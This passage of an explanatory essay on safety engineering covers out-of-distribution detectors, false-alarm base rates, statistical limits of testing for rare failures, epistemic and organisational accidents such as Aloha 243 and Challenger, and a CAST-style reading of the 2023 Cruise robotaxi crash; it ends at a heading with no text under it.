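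Image quality still depends on the site. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) reports that cameras in Thailand's national programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. MDedge, a medical news site, reports an American comparison in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were unusable, against 14.5% from specialist clinics, where a trained photographer took them. Continuing to check a sample of results can limit the damage from unknown weaknesses. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes an English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in which software could replace the first human grader if people assessed every positive result and a random 10% of the negatives.

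### Detecting unfamiliar input

The Thai system rejected images for poor quality. Engineers can also add an out-of-distribution detector, which looks more generally for inputs unlike the training data and, when it finds one, slows the machine, calls a person or starts another fallback.

The simplest detectors use the component's own confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw score sₖ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

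pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 5, 1 and 0 into about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The detector raises an alarm if the largest of these numbers is below a threshold. But softmax compares the classes only with each other, so an unknown object that looks a little like a bus and nothing like the other classes can still get 0.976 for "bus".

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually after the network has turned each image into a list of features. Another method trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. It should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately, so a large error triggers the alarm. Separate detectors of this kind take more computing time than a confidence check, but they are less likely to share the main component's mistakes.

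Hodge and colleagues describe several ways in which detectors fail. Inputs that are almost familiar are the hardest. An object may have the texture and shape of something harmless in the training data but mean something quite different, which leaves few differences for the detector to pick up. Making a detector more sensitive to such small differences tends to make it react to harmless noise as well. In a comparison of 20 detection methods, performance fell clearly when the training labels were unreliable, and many methods could not distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that the classifier had got wrong. Another comparison found no method that was best for every model and dataset, though simple softmax confidence did best overall.

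Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would not reliably detect danger, because a car may safely pass a kind of vehicle it has never seen yet misjudge an ordinary-looking gap between two cones. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, and warn that being right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety.

### Why most alarms are false

Rare dangers make the 99% figure especially misleading. Let 1 input in 10,000 be truly dangerous, and let a detector catch 95% of the dangerous inputs while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

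95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and five dangerous inputs still pass without an alarm. Catching every dangerous input would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 8.7%. Half the alarms would be real only if false alarms fell to about 1 in 10,500 harmless inputs.

Combining images over time reduces false alarms less than it seems to. At a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred images, a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If errors were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the rate to one in a million. But three images taken within a third of a second are nearly identical, so a strange shadow that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause one in all three.

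Whether such a detector is useful depends on how the machine responds to an alarm. With about 105 false alarms for each real one, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents after the real alarm outweighs the total harm and inconvenience it causes after the false ones. Easing off the accelerator may pass that test, but stopping in a freeway lane probably does not. Calling a person causes little inconvenience the first time, but people soon learn that the alarm is nearly always wrong.

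In the sepsis study, only 2–4% of alerts preceded sepsis within four hours when every score above the threshold counted as an alert. Part of the reason is that the model repeats its prediction every 15 minutes, so one patient can generate many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats, and simulated doing so for eight hours after each alert. That would spare nurses many repeated alerts, but it relies on someone having taken the first one seriously.

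### Robots that run on general models

Engineers used to train most robot components for one job, with a fixed list of objects and a known camera. Many newer robots use large general models trained on huge and varied collections of images, text and robot movements. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and an instruction such as "move to the target pallet" and produces movements.

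With broad training, designers no longer need to assume that every object belongs to one of a dozen classes. That assumption was part of the problem in Tempe, where a woman pushing a bicycle fitted two classes. Broad training also weakens the assumption that the system will be used in places that look like those where engineers collected the data. A house on a truck is rare on any one road, but a worldwide collection of images may well include several.

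General training helps much less with the particular machine and site. A model can't learn from it that this robot's brakes are worn, that its map is an hour old or that the manager closed aisle 6 this morning. The model also depends on people describing their situation adequately. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did poorly when volunteers asked for help in their own words.

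Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, reviews research on such robots and argues for an independent check between the model's proposal and the robot's motors. Or heads a company, STATE16, under whose name the review appeared. A silent failure, in Or's definition, happens when the check lets an action through although

the action is unacceptable in the true state of the world, or the evidence available is not good enough to justify it

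The system keeps running and reports no error. Under the second condition, a robot that drives quickly round a blind corner has failed even if the aisle is empty. This strict definition is useful for safety because it stops engineers from treating a lucky outcome as evidence of safety.

Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared and needs a margin of 0.2 metres, so it must have a clear distance of

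1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

A pallet blocks part of the robot's view, so the robot can be sure of only the 0.8 metres ahead. The model proposes a shortcut down the aisle, a reasonable way to reach the target. A check for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with fetching a pallet. The motor controller accepts the speed because an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear. Each part does its job, but none checks whether the map is recent enough to trust. The missing check needs only the robot's speed, its braking ability and an accurate estimate of what it can see, so it doesn't require knowledge of how the model works.

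There is a good argument that broad training can solve the problem of rare conditions, because what is rare for one company is common somewhere, and more varied training data leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar to the model. The review by Hodge and colleagues cites a test in which CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, detected images that were close to familiar ones but did not belong with them, with over 90% accuracy. CLIP needed only the names of the outside classes. That result is impressive, but somebody had to supply the names, which is hard when nobody has thought of the condition. The review also warns that the accuracy of such models can collapse under slight noise or a small change of setting.

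The opposing argument is that broad training makes it harder to tell what a model can handle. An engineer can list the classes and cameras used to train a narrow component and check a new site against the list. Nobody can do this reliably for a model trained on billions of items, so its failures are harder to predict even if they are less frequent. Suppose a narrow model fails on 1 input in 1,000 and a detector flags 90% of those failures. A broad model fails on only 1 in 5,000, but the detector flags just 30% of its failures because they look plausible. The narrow model then has 1 undetected failure per 10,000 inputs, and the broad one has 1.4.

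These rates are invented, and a broad model with a better detector could easily do better on both. Field results from 2026 give some reason for caution, though they come from other systems. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before they entered coned-off lanes, so wide experience had not covered every layout. Epic's second sepsis model did better than its first after training on each hospital's own patients, but it still needed a different threshold at each hospital. A company that puts a general model into a robot should probably test it locally too, and separately count the failures that no detector flagged.

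## Why conditions are often found only after a failure

There are four possible explanations for why an unmodelled condition comes to light only when it causes a failure. Finding rare dangers usually takes more testing than anyone can carry out. Engineers may design their tests from the same model as the system, so that both omit the same things. People may be bad at noticing gaps in a list of hazards. Or somebody may know about the condition but work in an organisation that does not act on it. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same accident, but they call for different remedies.

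### Rarity

Some dangerous conditions occur so seldom that a test programme will probably never meet them, while a fleet in service runs for much longer and eventually will. The 3 / n limit on the rate of surprises applies to failures as well, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Let p be the probability of a failure on one trial, such as a mile of driving. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

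(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

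To show that a car causes fewer than one death per hundred million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, which lowers the requirement to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the company would need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars.

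*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct in general but hardly affects these two figures, because the first comes from the exact formula above and the second involves 96 deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year estimate "just silly" because nobody is limited to a hundred cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good point, and fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. These figures count deaths and serious injuries together, so they do not show how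 far the cars have driven without a death. Large fleets make rare conditions easier to find, but mostly by encountering them in service. They collect their evidence on public roads, where the public is exposed to whatever earlier tests missed.

Aviation has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failures of one experimental program and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach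 the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone who tests one copy for a year has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of seeing any particular fault of this kind. If 10,000 customers run the program all year, the same fault appears about twice.

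Engineers usually have other evidence before they start such a test, and Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to include it. Suppose they are 90% confident beforehand that a car's death rate is at most one in ten billion miles, and want to be 95% confident that it is below one in a hundred million. The odds have to rise from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1. On the most pessimistic assumption, a car that misses the target misses it only slightly, and n miles without a death then raise the odds as follows:

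9 × exp((10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) × n) = 19

This gives n ≈ 75 million miles, a quarter of the original 300 million. This reduction depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of k earlier projects, and there is no other evidence, the probability that it will succeed next time is (k + 1) / (k + 2). This probability reaches 90% after eight successes. But the eight earlier systems would have to be similar to the new one, and somebody would have to know that they had met such a demanding target.

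Apart from the effect of fixing bugs, all these calculations assume that the chance of failure is constant and that the trials are independent. In the last calculation, each project is a trial. But a software update can change the chance of failure, and a storm can put many cars in floodwater at once. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini accepts that conditions are not normally constant, but defends the calculations as a best case. If a company's evidence is too weak even when every past mile counts, excluding some of those miles only makes it weaker.

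### Estimating what nobody has met yet

A company can also use its records to estimate how often it will meet something new. Suppose test drivers have logged 200 oddities, and 25 of them are of kinds that appear in the log only once. Remove any one entry and check whether the other 199 include another of the same kind. For 25 of the 200 entries they do not, so each of those would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest. The estimated probability that the next oddity will be of a new kind is therefore

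25 / 200 = 12.5%

or about one in eight. This is the Good–Turing estimate. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, presented it for samples of animals and acknowledged Alan Turing's contribution.

The method requires almost no assumptions about how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but the log has to be a random sample of the conditions the cars will meet next. The log also has to be complete, because the estimate leaves out any kind of oddity that drivers never notice. The estimate also varies by chance. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes five simulated samples, each of 100 random draws from the numbers 1 to 1,000. About 90% of the numbers were still unseen each time, but the estimates ranged from 84% to 96%.

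The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If ten of the 25 single entries are unusual arrangements of cones, an engineer could file them all under "construction zone", which is already in the log. The estimate would then fall to 15 / 200, or 7.5%, even though nothing on the road had changed. Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes suggest that such a broad label can hide important differences. The estimate also includes every new kind of oddity, dangerous or not, and most may be harmless.

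Some conditions that are discovered late are common in operation. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity and the Patriot's growing clock error were normal in use but missing from the tests, so more testing of the same kind would not have found them.

### Tests based on the designers' model

If tests share the system model's omissions, passing them is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a design leaves out an important condition. If testers have their own sources of knowledge and would catch such an omission 80% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance that one remains to

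(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If they work from the designers' model and would catch it 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.5%. The test report could look the same in both cases.

Littlewood and Strigini make a similar criticism of other kinds of evidence. Engineers often derive a reliability model directly from the design, so the model neglects errors such as omissions in the specification. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, they note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software supplies the right inputs and judges the outputs correctly. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out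 to be false.

Separate teams can share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson suspected that their programs failed together because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and a simple calculation shows how large that effect can be. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, both fail together on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of them. If all the failures fall in the hardest tenth of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, both fail together on

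0.1 × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

of all inputs, which is ten times as often.

But people do not share all their blind spots. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that using separately developed versions of software improves reliability to some degree. Tests can also draw their conditions from outside the model, as a turntable test of Schiaparelli's sensor unit would have done. So this explanation is strongest for projects that base both the design and the tests on one description of the world.

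### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer goes further, arguing that even excellent testing will miss some false assumptions. Downer's article *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011) starts from the premise that every technology depends on theories about things like materials and loads. Tests always differ from real use in some ways, and engineers need those same theories to judge which differences matter. No finite number of tests can settle all these judgements, so even engineers who do everything properly will hold some false beliefs, and an accident may be the first sign that a belief is false. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that was wrong but reasonable to hold at the time.

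Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which small faults happen to combine in a complex system whose parts closely affect one another. The same combination is unlikely to happen again, so engineers can learn little from it. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until engineers correct the false belief behind it. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience with them.

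Downer's main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet (5.5 metres) of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail safely. Metal straps under the skin were supposed to make a growing crack turn, so that a small flap would open and release the cabin pressure in a controlled way. Boeing had also pressurised a half-section of the fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the design life, and found no cracks. But that section was new, while the Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, many of them short hops in salty air. The glue in the joints between its skin panels had failed, which let in moisture and put extra load on the rivets. Small cracks grew from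 many neighbouring rivet holes and joined up, and the straps did not contain the tear.

The NTSB's 1989 report gives more support to the view that the accident was preventable. Boeing had known about problems with the glued joints since the early 1970s, had changed its production method and had sent airlines instructions for inspecting older aircraft. In 1987 the FAA ordered inspections for cracks, but on fewer joints than Boeing had proposed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but did not tell the staff.

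The two accounts are mostly about different assumptions. Boeing and the FAA knew that the glue could fail and that cracks could follow. The less familiar danger was that many small cracks could join up and make the straps ineffective. Belief in the straps probably made missed cracks seem less serious. The case supports Downer on the assumption about the straps. It gives weaker support to the claim that the whole accident was unavoidable, because a good inspection could have found the cracks without any new theory of how they join up.

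Downer's general argument is hard to refute, since nobody can test everything. But it doesn't show how many accidents are epistemic, and it is difficult to prove that any particular one was, because somebody has to judge afterwards whether the false belief was reasonable. The company involved has an obvious interest in the answer. Boeing's engineers, for example, could have run the pressure test on a fuselage with deliberately weakened joints. The disagreement is over whether they should have thought of doing so before 1988.

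### Missing branches

People may also stop looking too soon because an incomplete list looks complete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with the causes of a car failing to start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Some participants saw a tree with six main causes and a branch for "all other problems". Others saw one of two trees that each left out three of the main causes. Everyone estimated the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch.

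| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Judging by the full-tree estimates, people given the first shortened tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", and people given the second should have put 61.1% there. They moved only about 16% and 28%, respectively, of the share belonging to the removed causes to that branch, and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Professional car mechanics showed the same bias.

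Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar effect in 1988 among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Other researchers have questioned its cause. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued the same year that people partly redefine the remaining branches. Someone whose tree has no starting-system branch may reasonably count an electrical fault in that system as a battery problem, in which case they have not forgotten it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the branches they are shown, then adjust too little. Going from seven branches to four raises an even share from 14% to 25%, a factor of 1.75. The probability given to "all other problems" rose by a similar factor (1.8) in the first shortened tree but by 2.9 in the second, so even division cannot be the whole explanation.

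The experiment is good evidence that people underestimate what a list leaves out, but it did not test how well they can find the missing items. Engineers have weeks for a hazard analysis, can consult colleagues and past accident reports, and build their own trees. A reviewer or regulator who receives a finished tree is much closer to the participants' position, and may also find the tree convincing because they underestimate what it omits.

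### Warnings that organisations do not act on

The sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on British accidents and disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that disasters typically follow an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up without anyone acting on them. People may misread these events because of fixed beliefs in their organisation, or because a more obvious problem distracts them. They may dismiss complaints from outsiders. Sometimes several organisations each have part of the information and nobody puts it together.

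One of Turner's main cases was a collision at Hixon, Staffordshire, in January 1968. A train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and 11 people died. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train. The transporter was 148 feet (45 metres) long and was moving at about 2 mph (0.9 metres per second), so it needed about 50 seconds just to travel its own length. The system was safe for slow loads only if their drivers knew they were supposed to telephone the signalman first. The haulage company had narrowly escaped a collision at another automatic crossing in 1966. It had written to British Railways about the danger and received a dismissive reply.

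Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how insiders can see a warning many times and come to accept it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found O-ring damage, which the original design did not allow for, on a returned booster in 1981. They investigated it, decided that enough margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. Later damage seemed normal if it fell within the limits they had already accepted, and they expanded those limits when it did not. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She argues that managers were mostly following NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

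Flight records contained a stronger warning about cold than the people discussing the Challenger launch recognised. Officials had looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage, leaving out those without it. According to the presidential commission on the accident, O-rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of 20 warmer flights.

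Surviving a few such events is also weak evidence of safety. If damage had carried the same, independent chance of disaster on each of those seven flights, the 95% upper limit on that chance would be

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

Seven successful flights were therefore compatible with a failure risk of about one in three per flight. (The 3 / n approximation is too rough for so few trials.) Engineers had other reasons to think the margin was adequate, but the successful flights alone could not justify much confidence.

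Experiments suggest that people tend to read near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to drive on, even though they had the same information as the others about the probability of damage.

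A near miss can make people complacent, but Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin reported in 2012 that people became more cautious if it showed how close the harm had come. A report that "the rover nearly lost a wheel in the storm" is more likely to lead to a repair than one that "the rover got through the storm", even though both may describe the same event.

The organisational theories, like much accident research, mostly start from disasters. This is a weakness because engineers on any large project accept many small deviations, and most of these deviations harm nobody. To show that accepting deviations is a useful warning sign, researchers would also need to count them in projects that went well. Vaughan's theory may describe normal engineering as much as it explains a failure, which is partly Vaughan's point.

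### The view that somebody already knew

Cases like these support the rival view that few of these conditions are really unknown and that the main difficulty is getting knowledge to the people who need it. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is one of the best examples. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that made both reactors, wrote a memo in February 1978 calling for clearer instructions to operators, but these had not reached Three Mile Island when the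 accident happened.

Several failures from earlier sections also fit this view, but what people knew varied a lot:

| Case | What somebody knew beforehand | What nobody had apparently done |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Operators had already misread the same fault | Sent the other plants new instructions |
| Patriot at Dhahran | The range gate shifted by 20% in eight hours | Worked out when tracking would fail |
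| Mars Polar Lander | The leg sensors gave false signals | Put this in the software requirements |
| Ariane 5 | Some conversions could overflow, and the launcher had a new trajectory | Checked one against the other |
| ispace's first lander | Maps showed the crater | Simulated the filter over its rim |

Somebody had direct evidence of the dangerous behaviour itself in only the first two cases. In the other three, people knew separate facts that became alarming only in combination. Some cases, such as Qantas flight 72, had no known warning of this kind.

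The rival view most weakens the argument from rarity. The condition behind the Three Mile Island accident had occurred before, so finding it did not require another million hours of testing. If the people responsible for an accident had good evidence against their assumption, the rival view also undermines the claim that the accident was epistemic. It weakens the argument about shared blind spots less, because a test team can miss something that another department knows well. It is quite consistent with the research on judgement and organisations, which helps explain why people may not act on a warning they have.

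Evidence that warnings came before accidents is plentiful but biased. Turner's 84 reports all concern things that went wrong. Investigators also search the files for anything relevant, and hindsight makes the right memo look more obvious than it was. Suppose only one in every 1,000 safety concerns an organisation receives correctly describes a coming accident. Investigators could still find a warning before every accident, but a manager who predicted an accident from any one concern would almost always have been wrong. To find out how useful warnings are, researchers would have to follow up a random sample of concerns, including those from systems that never failed.

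Some warnings are hard to act on mainly because nobody has recorded the assumption they contradict. Holloway and Johnson say research is needed on how to recognise when a system in operation has violated its designers' assumptions. If the Patriot's manuals had stated how long the system could run before it lost track of a Scud, the crew at Dhahran could have known that the army's vague warning about long run times applied to them.

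## What incident investigations can show

If nobody wrote an assumption down before an accident, investigators have to work it out from what the system did. This usually takes four steps:

1. Fix the sequence of events, with times, from recordings and physical traces.
2. Find where the machine's picture of the world first differed from the world in a way that mattered.
3. State what would have had to be true for the machine's behaviour to be safe.
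4. Find out who relied on that statement, and why no test or review challenged it.

In Jackson's terms, investigators know what the machine did and that the requirement failed, and they look for the false or missing statement in W. Often more than one statement could be the one they are looking for. For Jackson's lift, it could be "the car coasts 8 inches" or "someone re-measures the coasting distance as the brakes wear". The first suggests correcting a number, and the second suggests a maintenance schedule. The third step therefore takes judgement, while the first two are mostly about physical facts. The fourth is about people's reasons, which companies often record badly.

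### CAST

Nancy Leveson's Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a disciplined way of doing this and is most useful for the fourth step. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, chooses actions using a process model, its stored picture of what it controls. Feedback is supposed to keep that model up to date.

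*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides CAST into five stages. Investigators first collect the basic facts, including the loss, the hazard and the events just before it. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and which feedback each controller receives. Next they examine each controller, then look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination. Finally, they draw up recommendations.

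According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, investigators record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain those actions and the errors in its process model. The diagram includes managers and engineers as well as machines and operators, so an investigator who has explained only the last person's mistake can see that the investigation is unfinished.

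### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That evening in San Francisco, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in a traffic lane, and a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in one filing. Exponent's gives these times:

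| Seconds from impact | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and a turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Car hits her, and software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
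| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest | 0 |

The Cruise car moved off to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that remote staff connected when it was already partway through the manoeuvre. This sequence rules out an early explanation, recorded in notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, which linked the pull-over to remote staff having described the crash as a minor collision.

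The software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision because it relied on the woman's tracked position from just before the impact. By then she was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg. The track placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for a less severe response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mapping error kept the software from recognizing this, so the car drove on to find another place to stop.

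The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the pull-over, because the collision rules treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

One could state the failed assumption as "the last tracked position shows where the person is at impact" or as "nobody is under the car or in its path when it pulls over". The second is better because a safe pull-over requires only that, and it can hold even when the tracking is wrong. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to check for a person before any movement after a crash. The car had some evidence to check, since a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

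Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems. It promised a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October, but did not explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the two assumptions the update addressed.

Exponent called the car's mistake about the type of impact the root cause and the mapping error a contributing factor. Correcting either would presumably have kept the car where it was. Leveson argues that there is no real basis for singling out one such factor as "the" cause. Ranking the remedies is still useful in practice, because a check for a trapped person would help everywhere and a corrected map only at that spot.

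The published findings about the first impact are less convincing. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. But it also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Koopman adds that the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up was safe only if she also did not come back into the lane.

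The public record contains little about the fourth step. Both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work. Exponent read Cruise's justification for where its cars may pull over, but the details are redacted in the published version. Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

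After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating comparable situations. Its tools could apparently represent such a crash once somebody knew what to look for, so the main problem beforehand was probably that nobody had asked about this kind of crash.

A CAST analysis would also cover the remote staff, contractors in Arizona who could see video from the car but had no chance to stop it from moving off. Koopman concludes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, yet Cruise's crisis team worked it out on its own at 3:45 the next morning. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw. Better tracking software would not fix the communication gap between the remote staff and the crisis team.

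### Studies of many incidents

A single investigation cannot show which kinds of mistake are common. In the 1990s the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tried to find out for industrial control systems. Its booklet *Out of Control* sorted 34 incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
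| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Specification and later changes account for nearly two-thirds of the incidents. This fits the view that systems often work as specified, but their developers were wrong about the operating conditions. But HSE warned that the sample was small. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could be from about 29% to 61%. Assigning one primary cause to each incident also hides cases like Cruise's, where neither of two errors would have caused the incident alone.

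Leveson reviewed five spacecraft losses from 1996 to 1999 and found complacency, blurred responsibility and poor communication in all of them. In two of the losses, Ariane 5 and a Titan rocket carrying a Milstar military satellite, the faulty software performed a function that the flight did not need. The Titan left its satellite in a useless orbit because an unnecessary filter contained a wrong constant. On launch day the Titan's software was reporting no rotation, even though the launch pad turns with the Earth, and nobody was responsible for checking the readings.

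Several of the official reports blamed software without investigating how developers made the error or why nobody caught it, so Leveson had to look elsewhere for some of this information.

Like most accident research, the review covered only failures. If an investigator could find complacency in 80% of space projects, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding it in all five failed projects, even if it had no effect on failure. The more specific findings, such as a launcher carrying code it does not need, are more useful because an engineer can check for them.

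Walsh and Schulker analysed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and property damage. These mainly involved vehicles and other mobile systems, and the most common hazard in these cases was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Losses of freedom or income came mostly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, though the unsafe actions behind them may be.

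These categories are too broad to identify assumptions. "Failed to keep a minimum distance" covers both the Tempe and Cruise crashes, which had quite different causes. The database also depends largely on news coverage, so its proportions partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

### Hindsight, stopping points and thin reports

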